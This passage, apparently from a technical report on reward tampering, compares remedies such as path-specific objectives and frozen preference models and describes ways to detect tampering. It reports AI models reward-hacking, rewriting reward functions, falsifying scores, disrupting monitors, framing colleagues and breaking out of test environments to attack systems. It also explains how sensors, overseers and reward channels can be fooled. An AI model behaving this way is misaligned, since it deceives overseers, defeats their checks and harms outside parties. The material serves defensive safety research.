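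A sound objective therefore doesn't guarantee that a person sees an accurate record. A designer can remove two of the reasons for interference by letting the assistant explain what it knows and letting the person state what they want. Emmons and colleagues prove that when both can communicate this way, some optimal solution needs no interference, even if the person takes observations at face value and picks whatever looks best. They warn that messages take time and that people may misunderstand them. They also suggest that assistants disclose when they filter information and let users turn the filter off. These measures would help with another problem, since a list can look the same whether the assistant deleted entries to help the person or to hide its own mistakes.

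## Applying one method to all three failures

The remedies so far leave gaps. A frozen preference model still scores whatever the camera shows, and a belief-based reward doesn't stop an agent from replacing the reward function. The best candidate for a single method is the path-specific objective, which Farquhar and colleagues proposed in 2022. It scores an action by the return it would bring if certain variables kept the values they would have had without that action. The designer chooses these variables, which can include the sensor, the overseer's way of judging and the channel.

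### Delicate and stable variables

Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the world delicate if it is both subtle and manipulable. It is subtle if a designer can't easily write down a reward for it, and manipulable if an agent that sets out to influence it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs might be an example.

A variable may be subtle for several reasons. There may be no acceptable ranking of its values, or designers may not trust themselves to describe one. Both problems are common with an overseer's opinions. A reward may also be unenforceable, because an agent that has modified its reward function may no longer lose reward for having done so. This is the usual problem with the channel. The sensor has much the same problem, since a camera with a picture taped over its lens can't record the tape. Outside the feedback chain, the law may forbid designers from rewarding some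 kinds of influence, such as deliberately moving a market price.

Removing the incentive is enough only if the variable is also stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure in the right spots but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or uses it as a mallet. They also point to software that makes users type a command before it deletes their files, which prevents accidents but doesn't stop an intruder. The method suits systems like these, which withstand accidents but not deliberate attacks.

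### The objective

Let Z stand for the delicate variables, a for the action under evaluation and ā for a default action. An ordinary agent scores a by its expected return, with Z responding to a like everything else. The path-specific objective is

score(a) = E[ return if the agent takes a, but Z behaves as it would have under ā ].

For later steps, the calculation uses the policy the agent currently expects to follow. The full objective also subtracts the expected return of the default action, but this is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect the choice.

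In the causal influence diagram, the designer deletes every arrow into Z from the agent's actions and from the rest of the state. No directed path then leads from the action to Z, so by the theorem on instrumental control incentives, the agent has no such incentive over Z. Farquhar and colleagues prove this for any set of delicate variables. The deletion also removes indirect effects, so if good work would make an overseer more generous, the agent gets no credit for the extra generosity.

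The method needs one fewer assumption than current-reward-function optimisation, which requires the reward function to be private. Even if other people can read the function, the agent gains nothing by editing it to win their cooperation, because the path-specific objective counts only the cooperation that the default function would have brought.

### A person on the path

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the objective with an agent whose goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is standing on the short route, which runs along a river. The delicate variable is the person's position.

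| Action | If the person is on the path | If the person is in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | Reward 1, end | Reward 1, end |
| Take the short way | Nothing happens | Reward 10, end |
| Barge | Reward 0, the person falls in the river | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent barges the person off the path, takes the short way and gets a reward of 10. If the designer had thought to include a penalty of 11 for barging, the total would be −1. The path-specific agent calculates its reward as if the person stayed on the path. In that calculation the short way gives a reward of 0 even after barging, so the agent takes the long way for a reward of 1.

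The agent still responds to changes it did not intend to cause. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short way. Farquhar and colleagues also gave the agent a 10% chance of acting at random at each step, so that it sometimes barged unintentionally. It then scored 1.43 on average, or 0.9 after the penalty for barging.

They consider this flexibility desirable in many cases. It is less desirable with tampering, because an agent that finds a camera already blocked may collect the extra reward, as a myopic agent would. It also has no reason to unblock the camera, just as the agent by the river would have no reason to pull the person out.

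### Choosing the baseline

To calculate the score, the designer must specify how Z would have behaved under the default action. The most principled way is a policy baseline, in which the designer picks a policy they trust and simulates how Z would develop if the agent followed it. This requires a good simulation of the whole system. Without one, the designer can use a state baseline, a rule for how Z usually changes by itself. The simplest state baseline is a fixed value, such as the present one, which works if the designer can record that value and expects it to change little.

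Whatever the choice, the value of Z in the calculation must not depend, even indirectly, on the action being evaluated, or the incentive to tamper returns. An inaccurate baseline that meets this condition still removes the incentive, but it may damage the rest of the objective.

In the diamond example, suppose someone has already taped the lens when the designer records the camera error, so the calculation uses an error of 4 for every action. Work then scores 4 + 4 = 8 and each form of tampering scores 2 + 4 = 6, so the agent still works. But if the overseer never gives a rating above 4, all four actions score 4, and the agent has no reason to prefer any of them.

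### Freezing the diamond example one link at a time

With honest work as the default action, the channel error and the camera error are 0 and generosity is 1. The designer freezes these variables one after another, and each row shows how the agent scores its options.

| Frozen variables | Work | Flatter | Tape | Forge | Agent's choice | Diamonds delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 5 | 6 | **7** | Forge | 2 |
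| Channel error | 4 | 5 | **6** | 2 | Tape | 2 |
| Channel and camera error | 4 | **5** | 2 | 2 | Flatter | 2 |
| All three | **4** | 2 | 2 | 2 | Work | 4 |

Each of the first two repairs stops the behaviour it targets, but neither yields any extra diamonds. A designer who checked only for forged messages would call the first repair a success. The order of the repairs makes no difference, because each form of tampering earns the agent more reward than working does, and the agent needs only one of them.

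In principle, then, one formula covers all three failures. The designer applies it to three variables, and the agent works.

### Older remedies as special cases

Farquhar and colleagues argue that several earlier remedies already used this formula without stating it:

| Remedy | Delicate variable | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Decoupled approval | The mechanism that produces the reward | The agent's own policy, with a separately drawn action |
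| Counterfactual reward | The reward function | A safe policy |
| Frozen preference model | The user's preferences | A fixed value |
| Current-reward-function optimisation | The reward function | The present value |

This result explains why methods with such different origins behave alike. It also shows that they all need the delicate variable to be stable, a requirement their inventors had not acknowledged.

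The frozen preference model fits the formula best. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues apply it to a recommender, which then chooses posts by the clicks they would get if users' opinions had not changed.

Current-reward-function optimisation fits only in its TI-ignoring form, because a TI-considering agent may still have an incentive to preserve its reward function. Counterfactual reward fits less well. Everitt and colleagues show that it leaves the agent an incentive to gather information, whereas the path-specific objective removes every incentive involving the reward function.

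The comparison helps explain why decoupled approval can fail when tampering raises only the answers about tampering. The baseline is the agent's own policy, so it already includes the tampering. If the action came instead from a policy that never tampers, those answers would never be inflated, and work would still get more approval than tampering. But the agent would then learn only from situations that the safe policy reaches, and Uesato and colleagues did not test this version.

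None of these four remedies deals with the sensor. The strongest evidence for a common method therefore covers only the overseer and the channel, and the argument for extending the method to the sensor relies on the general proof.

### What it takes to freeze each link

Freezing a variable in the diamond example means writing a different number into an equation, but in a real system the designer has to find out what the reward would have been. How to do this differs for each link.

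**The channel** is easiest to handle when it consists of code. The designer keeps a copy of the reward function and runs it on any state, real or predicted. LEGO-RL, a training system for coding agents, does something close to this when it reverts changes to test files before grading. The original tests then determine the grade, although the agent's program may still interfere while they run. Messages from a person are harder to handle, because a copy of the receiving program doesn't reveal what the person sent. The designer needs a record of the messages from before they entered the channel, kept where the agent can't reach it.

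For **the sensor**, the designer has to know what an untouched camera would have shown. This is harder than running reward code because the sensor's input is the world. To work out the count from an untouched camera, the designer needs the true number of diamonds, which the camera was meant to measure. A simulator can supply that number. Outside a simulator, someone has to estimate it from other evidence, and if the estimate comes from the agent's own model, the result is a belief-based reward.

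The estimate can bring the incentive back. Suppose a scale under the box weighs the diamonds, and the designer estimates their number by giving the camera a weight w and the scale a weight 1 − w. After honest work both read 4. After taping, the camera reads 6 and the scale reads 2, so the estimate is

6w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 4w.

This exceeds 4 if w is more than one half. A designer who trusts the camera more than the scale has not frozen the camera error, because the estimate still rises when the agent tapes the lens.

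For **the overseer**, the designer must also estimate how that person would judge this record if the agent had never influenced them. Ratings from before the agent's arrival help, as do ratings from people who have never used it. With the other two variables frozen, flattery beats work only if the estimate of generosity rises above 2, so a modest error does no harm here. But nobody can observe the true value, so the designer can't know how large the error is.

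In a reply to a critique of the frozen preference model, one commentator points out that an individual user's original opinions are hard to estimate. A recommender has only the user's past clicks, so it has to combine data from many people to build a usable model. It is then very difficult to separate what those people thought before they saw the posts from what they thought afterwards. One solution is to learn from only one post per user, but this discards much of the data.

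### Effects that no experiment can measure

Even a designer who can observe every variable may be unable to calculate the score. Farquhar and colleagues warn that, except for effects within a single step, experiments can't identify the path-specific effects the method needs. This happens when something the agent changes affects the reward along one path that should count and another that should not.

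Suppose the box is equally likely to receive cut or rough diamonds, regardless of whether the agent works or takes the default action. The overseer comes to prefer whichever kind arrives, and gives a rating of 1 if the diamonds match this preference and 0 if they don't. The rating is therefore 1 in every actual run.

To score the work action, the designer has to imagine an overseer whose taste formed on the diamonds that would have arrived under the default action. This overseer then rates the diamonds that arrive after work. The rating is always 1 if the same random draw would have decided both deliveries, but it averages 0.5 if the deliveries are independent. No number of trials can show which is the case, because each run shows only one of the two deliveries.

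A designer can rerun a simulator with the same random events and a different action, but in the real world has to make an assumption about how the other action would have turned out. The exception for single steps may be one reason decoupled approval is practical, since it trains each action only on immediate approval and needs no model of what would have happened later.

Armstrong and Gorman, in *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021), identify a related problem for agents that learn from past data. They imagine a mobile game that picks opponents for new players to sell them weapons. A longsword and a flashy mace are equally good, but the mace costs more. Losing to someone with a mace leads a player to overrate maces, but the player also starts learning to use one.

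The designer freezes the player's ranking of the weapons but not their skill. The agent must now predict what a player would buy if they had begun to learn the mace but still ranked the two weapons equally. The data contain no such player, so they fit both a model in which this player buys the cheaper longsword and a model in which the player buys the mace. If the agent has learned the second model, it still expects to sell maces and chooses the manipulative opponent.

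Armstrong and Gorman conclude that freezing generally works badly when the frozen and unfrozen variables carry the same information. The agent may keep manipulating people, or rely on a few odd cases and become unpredictable. For instance, if the only players who learned the mace without overrating it were artists who bought it for its looks, the agent would base its treatment of everyone on those artists. This is a serious problem for an overseer, because their standards, knowledge and mood tend to change together.

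### Freezing too little or too much

The proof covers only the variables on the designer's list. Suppose a second overseer works on Fridays and rates every diamond at 3. The agent can use its first step to delay the job until Friday and then deliver 2 diamonds. If "generosity" on the list means the usual overseer's generosity, waiting scores 3 × 2 = 6 and beats work even with all three variables frozen. If it means the generosity of whoever gives the rating, waiting scores only 2. The designer has to foresee this way of raising the score or define the variable broadly enough to cover it.

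Freezing too much removes the reason to do the task. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) tested path-specific objectives in two small games. In one, a player who is strong 90% of the time decides whether to defend or retreat. An opponent sees the decision and attacks if the player seems weak. The player earns 2 for avoiding an attack and 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

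With no remedy, the player learned always to defend, so the opponent took it for strong even when it was weak. With the path-specific objective, which left out the player's effect on the opponent's decision, the player learned to retreat when it was weak.

In the other game, the player knows a number and the opponent bets on what it is. The player gets a reward when the bet is right, but 10% of the time it can get a larger one by misleading the opponent. All its reward comes from influencing the opponent, so when the objective left out this influence, every policy scored the same and the player learned nothing.

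Sahbane and colleagues also tried shielding, which adopts a better-performing policy only if a check finds that it does not deceive the opponent. This produced the best honest policy in both games. However, the check must cover every possible situation, and the method needs a safe policy to start from, so it may not be practical outside small games.

For the same reason, a designer should freeze the overseer's standard rather than the rating. If the rating were frozen, the agent in the diamond example would have no reason to deliver anything. An objective that ignores the agent's whole effect on a person also rules out teaching and honest persuasion, so the designer has to decide which effects to keep. Farquhar and colleagues call this a complicated ethical decision.

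### Drift without an incentive

If the list is right and the baseline is good, the agent has no incentive to influence a frozen variable, but may still change it. A reply to Armstrong and Gorman shows what the method can achieve, using the example of a site that suggests five posts in turn. The user leaves at the first post they don't click. They click a post about cats half the time. They click a first post about pandas 40% of the time, but it makes them so fond of pandas that they click every later panda post.

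Five cat posts bring 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625 + 0.03125 ≈ 0.97 clicks on average, and five panda posts bring 5 × 0.4 = 2. With the user's opinions frozen, the panda posts are worth only 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 + 0.026 + 0.010 = 0.66, so the site shows cat posts. But if every available post changed people's opinions, the site would still change them, with no constraint on how.

Farquhar and colleagues found this sort of drift in a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. The recommender received a reward of 1 for each click. Users who clicked became more active, and all users became more interested in whatever they saw. A population of recommenders learned in parallel, and from time to time copies of the best ones replaced the worst. Without a remedy, the recommenders gradually attracted predictable users and made their tastes even more predictable.

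For this selection, the path-specific versions scored the recommenders as if users' tastes had followed a baseline. One version kept the original tastes, another simulated the effect of random recommendations, and the third assumed that users came to like their favourite topic slightly more at every step. All three slowed the drift by similar amounts, with the simulated baseline slightly ahead. Accuracy barely fell, and training took at most 15% longer. Users' loyalty to the site, which the designers had not held to a baseline, changed as much as before.

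Users' tastes still drifted. Even random recommendations changed their tastes, because users came to like what they saw. An accurate recommender changed them faster because it showed people the same topics more often. An older method moves recommenders between groups of users so that each recommender benefits less from the changes it causes. This method reduced drift at first by slowing learning, but it did worse in the long run because it eventually made the recommenders more accurate, which increased drift.

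The experiment is good evidence that the objective removes the extra drift caused by the incentive, but it also clearly shows that removing this drift isn't always enough. The simulated users were unstable by design, so the result doesn't measure how much real users would drift.

No test can prove that a variable is stable, though a single example can prove that it is unstable. Farquhar and colleagues think it may be reasonable to assume stability for a reward function that designers can isolate, and for political preferences that already withstand competing pressures. The assumption is less certain for physical equipment, since even the REALab agent with secure rewards sometimes disturbed the registers. An overseer who reads an agent's work every day is probably the least stable of the three, since the work will affect them whatever the agent's objective.

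### Combining separate remedies

Instead of using one formula throughout, Everitt and colleagues choose a remedy for each type of tampering and combine them. At step k, their joint design maximises the expected sum of

R(Bₜ; Θₖ)

over the later steps t. Here Bₜ is what the agent's present model would believe at step t, and Θₖ is the present reward function. The agent is TI-ignoring about both, so it plans as if neither the model nor the function would change.

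In the diamond example, suppose the present function gives 1 for each diamond and the model accounts for tape on the lens. Work then scores 4 and each form of tampering scores 2, the same as when the designer froze all three variables.

The joint design has no separate variable for the overseer, who influences the agent only by updating the reward function. The agent gains nothing from flattery, which can raise later reward functions but not the present one. The equations Everitt and colleagues give for this design omit the agent's influence on later reward functions, but including it would not create an incentive, because those functions do not occur in the sum the agent maximizes. However, the agent adopts each new function as it arrives. If its work changes the overseer as a side effect, the agent will then serve the changed standard, whereas an agent using a snapshot of the reward function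 would keep the original one.

Everitt and colleagues observe that nearly all their remedies keep a sensitive variable out of the objective in one of two ways. Some, such as current-reward-function optimisation, use the variable's present version, and the resulting agents may reverse course when it changes. Others, such as direct learning and counterfactual reward, use a hidden variable that the agent can't influence, but these are harder to specify and take more computation. A designer who combines remedies can choose between the two approaches for each link, for example by using the present reward code but a prediction of what an uninfluenced overseer would say.

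The drawback is that the joint design needs all the assumptions of both current-reward-function optimisation and belief-based reward. If the model has no variable for the camera's condition, for example, taping scores 6 again, however well the other parts work. Everitt and colleagues proved their results on diagrams and left practical algorithms and tests for later.

In practice, the path-specific objective is most useful for organising the work. To apply it, the designer has to name each delicate variable, choose a baseline for it and say how to estimate the result. The separate remedies are different ways to make that estimate, and a designer will usually need more than one.

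The table shows whether each method removes the incentive to tamper with each link, and under what assumption. "Proved" means the result has a proof under that assumption. "Tested" means researchers tried the method on trained agents. "Inferred" means the result follows from the diagrams or examples above but has no proof or test of its own.

| Method | Overseer | Channel | Sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
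| Path-specific objective | Yes, if the designer can estimate an uninfluenced judgement (proved; tested on simulated users) | Yes, if the list includes every route to the reward (proved) | Yes, if the designer can estimate the true state without relying on the sensor (general result proved; use on sensors inferred) |
| Frozen preference model | Yes, if the ratings predate the agent's influence (proved) | No, since the agent can still forge the result (inferred) | No, since the model scores what the camera shows (inferred) |
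| Direct learning | Yes, except for gathering information, if the evidence affects only what the agent believes (proved) | Yes, on the same assumption (proved) | No, if the agent scores observations (inferred) |
| Counterfactual reward | Yes, except for gathering information, if the agent can predict the overseer under the safe policy (proved; tested on a small grid) | Yes, on the same assumption (proved) | No, if the agent scores observations (inferred) |
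| Current-reward-function optimisation, TI-ignoring | Yes, if the overseer acts only through a private, state-based reward function (proved) | Yes, if the reward function is private and state-based (proved) | No, if the function scores observations (inferred) |
| Decoupled approval | Yes, if the influence shifts every answer equally (inferred) | Yes, if the corruption adds the same amount to every answer (proved; tested in REALab) | Only if a false record shifts every answer equally (inferred) |
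| Belief-based reward, TI-ignoring | No, if the overseer can still change the reward function (inferred) | No, if the agent can replace the reward function (inferred) | Yes, if the function reads beliefs correctly and observations sometimes reveal the truth (proved) |
| MONA | Only where tampering pays off in a later step, if approval does not depend on results (proved) | Same limit and assumption (proved; tested on tests written by a model) | Same limit and assumption (proved; tested in Camera Dropbox) |
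| Joint design | Yes, if the overseer acts only through the reward function (inferred) | Yes, if the reward function is private and state-based (proved) | Yes, on the assumptions for belief-based reward (proved) |

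## Checking whether a trained system still tampers

These guarantees apply to an agent that chooses optimally for its stated objective, which training doesn't necessarily produce. Training reinforces behaviour that earned reward in the situations the model encountered during training, and that behaviour may include tampering that the objective no longer favours. A designer therefore has to test the trained model as well as draw the diagram.

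### Incentives and learned behaviour

An agent's behaviour can differ from what its incentives favour. It may leave a message alone even though forging it would increase its reward, because it never tried forging during training. It may also forge a message when this doesn't increase its reward, because earlier training rewarded similar tricks, which is how METR explains o3's behaviour.

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that trained agents do not generally seek reward. Turner defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. The essay is about methods that adjust a policy directly, without planning. In these methods, reward only determines how strongly an update reinforces the actions the agent has just taken. If the agent never tries an action, training never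 reinforces it, however much reward the action would have earned.

Suppose that the policy in the diamond example starts out forging the message once in a million episodes, and that training lasts 100,000 episodes. If this rate doesn't change, the chance that the agent forges at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000 ≈ 0.095.

In about nine training runs out of ten, no update rewards forging, so the agents in those runs will go on delivering diamonds even though forging is still the optimal choice.

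The argument is less reassuring for language models. Their training text describes rigged tests and forged records, so they don't need to discover such actions by accident. They may also learn to seek reward as a general skill. Developers train one model on many tasks with different graders, and a policy that works out what each grader rewards can earn more than a policy with fixed habits. The learning rule reinforces only past actions, but if the model chose those actions by working out what the grader rewards, the rule reinforces that reasoning too.

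The broken-promise results for o3 come from a test of this possibility. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, fine-tune two copies of a model on invented news articles, papers and textbooks. In one set of documents, graders reward some feature f, such as a style of programming, while the company's leadership wants the opposite. The other set reverses the two preferences. The researchers then calculate

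grader gap = (rate of f if the grader rewards f) − (rate of f if the leadership wants f).

The gap is positive when a model follows the grader and negative when it follows the leadership. It tended to grow during an o3 training run that included no safety training, but stayed near zero when the documents set two other authorities against each other. As expected, a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to reward-hack showed a larger gap on one coding feature, at 86 points compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

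In another test, Højmark and colleagues asked a late version of a model for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt showed a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. *Greed Is Learned* (Che and Wu, 2026) reports a similar effect in agents that can see a running score or balance. Reinforcement learning trained a policy to pursue the displayed payoff at the expense of the task, even in domains it had not been trained on.

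Turner's argument therefore doesn't show that a trained model will ignore its grader, but it is still a good reason not to assume that every reward hack comes from a desire for reward. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model may skip difficult tests out of habit, without considering grading at all. This matters for testing because a habit should appear in situations that resemble the training tasks, while a reward-seeking model changes its behaviour when its beliefs about the grader change.

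Good behaviour under test can also come from other motives. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that the assumptions that make reward-seeking plausible also support a wider family of motives, including motives to influence what the deployed model does. A model with any of these motives might behave well when it believes it is being graded.

### Whether one kind of tampering leads to another

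If tampering with one link makes a model more likely to tamper with the others, a designer who finds one case should test all three links. A 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues was an early test of whether tampering spreads in this way. The training tasks ranged from flattering a user's political views to falsifying a checklist, and some models went on to rewrite their own reward function. Anthropic presented the experiment as a controlled study of how gaming might develop into more concerning behaviour.

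In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that models which learned to reward-hack on programming tasks in real training environments then misbehaved on unrelated tests. Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the study with open models at the UK AI Security Institute in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026). Their programming tasks allowed three hacks. In one setting, the prompt described the hacks and told the model not to use them. In another, the model first trained on about 70,000 synthetic documents that described the hacks, and the prompt didn't mention them. Because of a configuration error, some models received both treatments.

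The table gives results from some of the more misaligned runs. The overall score is the average rate of misaligned behaviour across six tests, two of which appear in the last columns.

| How the model learned of the hacks | Model | Overall score | Framed a colleague | Disrupted a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Olmo 32B | 6.4% | 27% | 7% |
| Prompt | GPT-OSS 20B | 4.1% | 4% | 18% |
| Documents | Olmo 7B | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
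| Documents | Olmo 32B | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |
| Both | Olmo 7B | 14.8% | 71% | 3% |

Disrupting a monitor is the behaviour closest to tampering with a sensor, and its rate didn't rise and fall with the overall score. The model that most often framed a colleague disrupted the monitor in only 3% of cases. A single misalignment score is therefore a poor guide to whether a model will tamper with a particular link.

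Some of the misalignment also had other causes. Training on the documents alone raised the misalignment scores of Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B before either had practised any hacks. The increase in one of the worst Olmo 7B models was not clearly significant, because a comparison model trained without access to the hacks also became somewhat more misaligned. GPT-OSS 120B became less misaligned when it received both treatments. Golechha and colleagues conclude that they could consistently produce reward hacking, but that it did not consistently spread to other misbehaviour.

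A later Anthropic experiment found more serious behaviour. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments known to be hackable, to see what an ordinary training run might produce if developers made little effort to prevent hacking. The resulting model, Hacker-Opus, was willing to tamper with its own reward function and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so that it could cheat on a task. In simulated security exercises, it broke out of its test environment and attacked other organisations' systems to steal an answer key. In one exercise it also tried to take over the grader.

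The model they started from never made such unauthorised attacks, so the hackable training is a plausible cause. Qi and colleagues do not give rates in their summary, so a designer can't use the experiment to judge how much hacking is too much. They found no evidence of self-preservation, sabotage of research or attempts to gain reward beyond the current episode. Hacker-Opus appeared aligned when a test had no clear grader and offered no reward for misbehaviour.

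One recommended approach is to attack training environments in advance to find exploits, monitor the records of training, and use inoculation prompting for hacks that slip through. In inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training that a hack is acceptable in that setting, so that it won't associate the hack with misconduct in general. This can limit the spread of tampering, but the hack still earns reward, so the original incentive remains.

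Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces trait selection decomposition, a formal method meant to measure which parts of training make a behaviour more common. If it works for tampering, a designer could identify the training pressure behind an increase in tampering instead of only measuring the increase afterwards.

### A check for each link

Each of the three earlier classifying questions suggests a comparison. For the **sensor**, the designer compares the record with a measurement the agent could not influence. For example, the designer can check a coding agent's report that a bug is gone by running the program on another machine with tests the agent has never seen. The second measurement should be of a different kind, because a trick that works on one camera may well work on another.

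To check for tampering with the **overseer**, a designer can compare the overseer's ratings with those of people the agent has not influenced. For example, the designer could randomly assign twenty overseers to work for a month with either the new agent or an older system, then ask them all to rate the same records. Suppose the first group rates a record of 2 diamonds at 5 on average, while the second rates it at 2. Because the assignment was random, the agent is a likely cause of the difference, but it may have taught its overseers something true. The designer can then give the second group the same verified information, such as a genuine price list. If their ratings also rise to 5, the information is enough to explain the difference. If they stay near 2, the designer has reason to suspect flattery or another form of influence.

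To check the **channel**, the designer compares the signal received with the signal sent. When a person gives the rating, this requires a record of the rating made before it enters the channel. When code gives the rating, the designer can run a clean copy of the code on the saved output and compare the scores. For stop commands, the designer has to send some and see whether the agent stops. The shutdown tests on language models show that the result means little unless the agent's instructions are clear.

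These comparisons are uninformative if they cover too few episodes. If an agent tampers in a fraction p of episodes, the chance that n randomly chosen checks all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ, even if each check is perfect. At a tampering rate of 1%, 50 checks find nothing about 61% of the time. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 300 checks, or about 3,000 if the rate is 0.1%.

The episodes must also give the agent a reason and an opportunity to tamper. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic acknowledges that its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests that target the behaviour directly, including a faulty security exercise that can't be solved within the permitted limits. Such a task makes checking easier because any success the agent reports must be false or achieved by breaking those limits.

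### Detecting false measurements

A designer often can't independently measure enough results to train a detector on. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) studies whether a detector can learn to recognise false measurements without that many independent measurements. It defines measurement tampering as interference with several measurements at once that makes a result look good when it isn't.

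Each of their four datasets has a trusted part and an untrusted part. Cases in the trusted part are simple enough that people can rule out tampering, so the measurements match the truth. In the untrusted part, the measurements may be false, and the detector gets no labels showing which ones are. When all measurements are positive, the detector has to distinguish real positives, where the desired result occurred, from fake positives, where it didn't.

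In one dataset, a short program represents a vault that holds a diamond. A protector and a robber each change the program, and three measurements then report the vault's greatest shine, its greatest hardness and a description of its contents. In a fake positive, the robber takes the diamond but leaves a rock that is just as hard, and the protector has altered the functions that report the shine and the description. All three measurements still indicate a diamond.

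The training data contain 5,000 trusted programs and 20,000 untrusted ones. Of the untrusted programs, 40% are real positives and 10% are fake positives, so one in five apparent successes is false. In another 15%, only some of the measurements are positive. A vault that still holds the diamond almost always gives three positive measurements, so a mixed result usually means that the diamond is gone and something has falsified at least one reading. A detector can learn this from the mixed cases without seeing the true answer.

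Roger and colleagues score a detector by the probability that it ranks a random real positive above a random fake one. Suppose it gives three real positives scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two fake positives scores of 0.6 and 0.3. The real positive has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the detector scores 5/6, or about 83%. A detector that guesses gets 50%, and so does one that has only learned to predict positive measurements, if it predicts them equally strongly for real and fake positives. Simple training tends to produce the second kind, because on the trusted data "the diamond is there" and "all measurements are positive" are always true together.

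Roger and colleagues' detectors did better than simple baselines on most of the datasets but did not reach maximum performance. None of the datasets contains tampering by a trained agent. People wrote the possible actions in the vault programs, and in a dataset of stories about an AI with a profit target, GPT-4 decided both what an auditor would find and whether the AI had really made the money. The results suggest that some detection is possible without true labels, but they don't measure how often a detector would catch a capable agent.

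Even a detector that ranks cases well can produce mostly false alarms when tampering is rare. Suppose it catches 80% of fake successes and wrongly flags 10% of real ones. If 20% of apparent successes are fake, then out of every 100 apparent successes it correctly flags 16 and wrongly flags 8, on average. If only 1% are fake, it correctly flags 0.8 and wrongly flags 9.9, so about 93% of its warnings are false. A designer can use such a detector to choose cases for closer inspection, but not to penalise an agent automatically.

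### Whether real and false success can always be told apart

The vault example comes from a 2021 report by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit. ARC imagined a system that predicts what a camera will show and asked how to make it report whether the diamond is really there. It later asked more generally whether, when a model can predict the same good measurements for two different reasons, there is always an efficient way to tell which reason applies.

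In arithmetic, a second calculation can show that a number is composite even though it passes a test for primes. If n is an odd prime, dividing 2ⁿ⁻¹ by n leaves a remainder of 1. But 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, also passes this test, so anyone who checks only this remainder will take it for a prime. Dividing 2²⁰ by 561 leaves 67, and 67² = 4,489 = 8 × 561 + 1, so dividing 67² by 561 leaves 1. If n is prime, only numbers that leave 1 or n − 1 have squares that leave 1. Since 67 is neither 1 nor 560, 561 isn't prime.

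ARC asks whether something like the second calculation always exists and is always fast enough to use. If not, some false successes would escape every practical detector, even one with full access to the model's internal workings. A designer could still use an independent measurement, if someone can make one.

Roger and colleagues are more hopeful about measurement tampering in particular, arguing informally that its structure might allow a detector to recognise it reliably. In their vault, for example, a diamond makes all three readings positive at once, while the fake positive needed a separate substitute for each reading. Adding different kinds of measurement should therefore make tampering harder and easier to recognise. But this advantage disappears if all the readings pass through one file or program, because the agent then only has to change that file or program.

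### An audit of agents that rewrite their own software

Some agents can change the software that measures them. A self-improving agent repeatedly edits its harness, which is the program that gives a language model tools and memory, runs its attempts at a task and often scores them. The agent tests each new version and keeps the ones that score best. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) gives an example in which two lines, hidden among harmless edits, replace the measured accuracy with 1.0 before the program saves it. This is a failure of the channel, and comparing the saved score with the measured accuracy would reveal it.

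Wang and colleagues classify each case in two ways. The first is the part of the process in which it occurs: running a version, evaluating it, selecting versions, recording results, or passing material on to later versions. The second is the obligation that the edit violates. There are seven:

- A measurement must support the conclusion drawn from it.
- A record must match what it represents.
- An edit must follow the required procedure.
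- An action must stay within its permissions.
- Protected files must remain intact.
- Results must carry the correct source.
- No required item may be missing.

The categories refer only to changes in the code, so an auditor doesn't have to guess what the agent intended. They are broader than tampering as defined here. For example, a result with the wrong source breaks an obligation even if it doesn't raise the agent's score.

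Wang and colleagues tested auditors on real harness changes from three systems, into which GPT-5.6 Sol had inserted pairs of edits. One edit in each pair violated an obligation, while the other was harmless but had the same location and apparent purpose. The auditors judged edits that the researchers pointed out and, in a separate task, had to find the tampering in a complete change themselves.

| Auditor | Correct verdicts on given edits | Tampering found | Harmless edits flagged | Cost of the search |
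|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 84.2% | 9.4% | $168.90 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.6% | 86.7% | 9.3% | $244.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.6% | 74.9% | 6.3% | $7.90 |
| Grok 4.6 | 83.6% | 59.8% | 3.2% | $120.40 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 56.0% | 24.8% | 0.2% | $14.70 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, fine-tuned for the task | 53.5% | 83.4% | 81.2% | $3.50 |

The share of tampering an auditor finds is not enough to judge it by. The fine-tuned Qwen model found nearly as much as Claude Opus 5, but did so by flagging most of the harmless edits too. The stronger auditors were also much better at finding tampering than at explaining it. When they searched for themselves, none identified the violated obligation in more than 61.3% of cases, or the affected part of the process in more than 53.3%.

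Wang and colleagues then used GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest of the accurate auditors, to audit published records from five systems. Four of the systems improve their own harnesses. The fifth, ScientistOne, is an automated research system that edits its workspace and shared settings.

| System | Iterations with a finding | Findings per iteration | Where findings were concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | Running versions (42%) |
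| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 | Evaluation (59%) |
| DGM | 63.1% | 1.18 | Recording (30%) |
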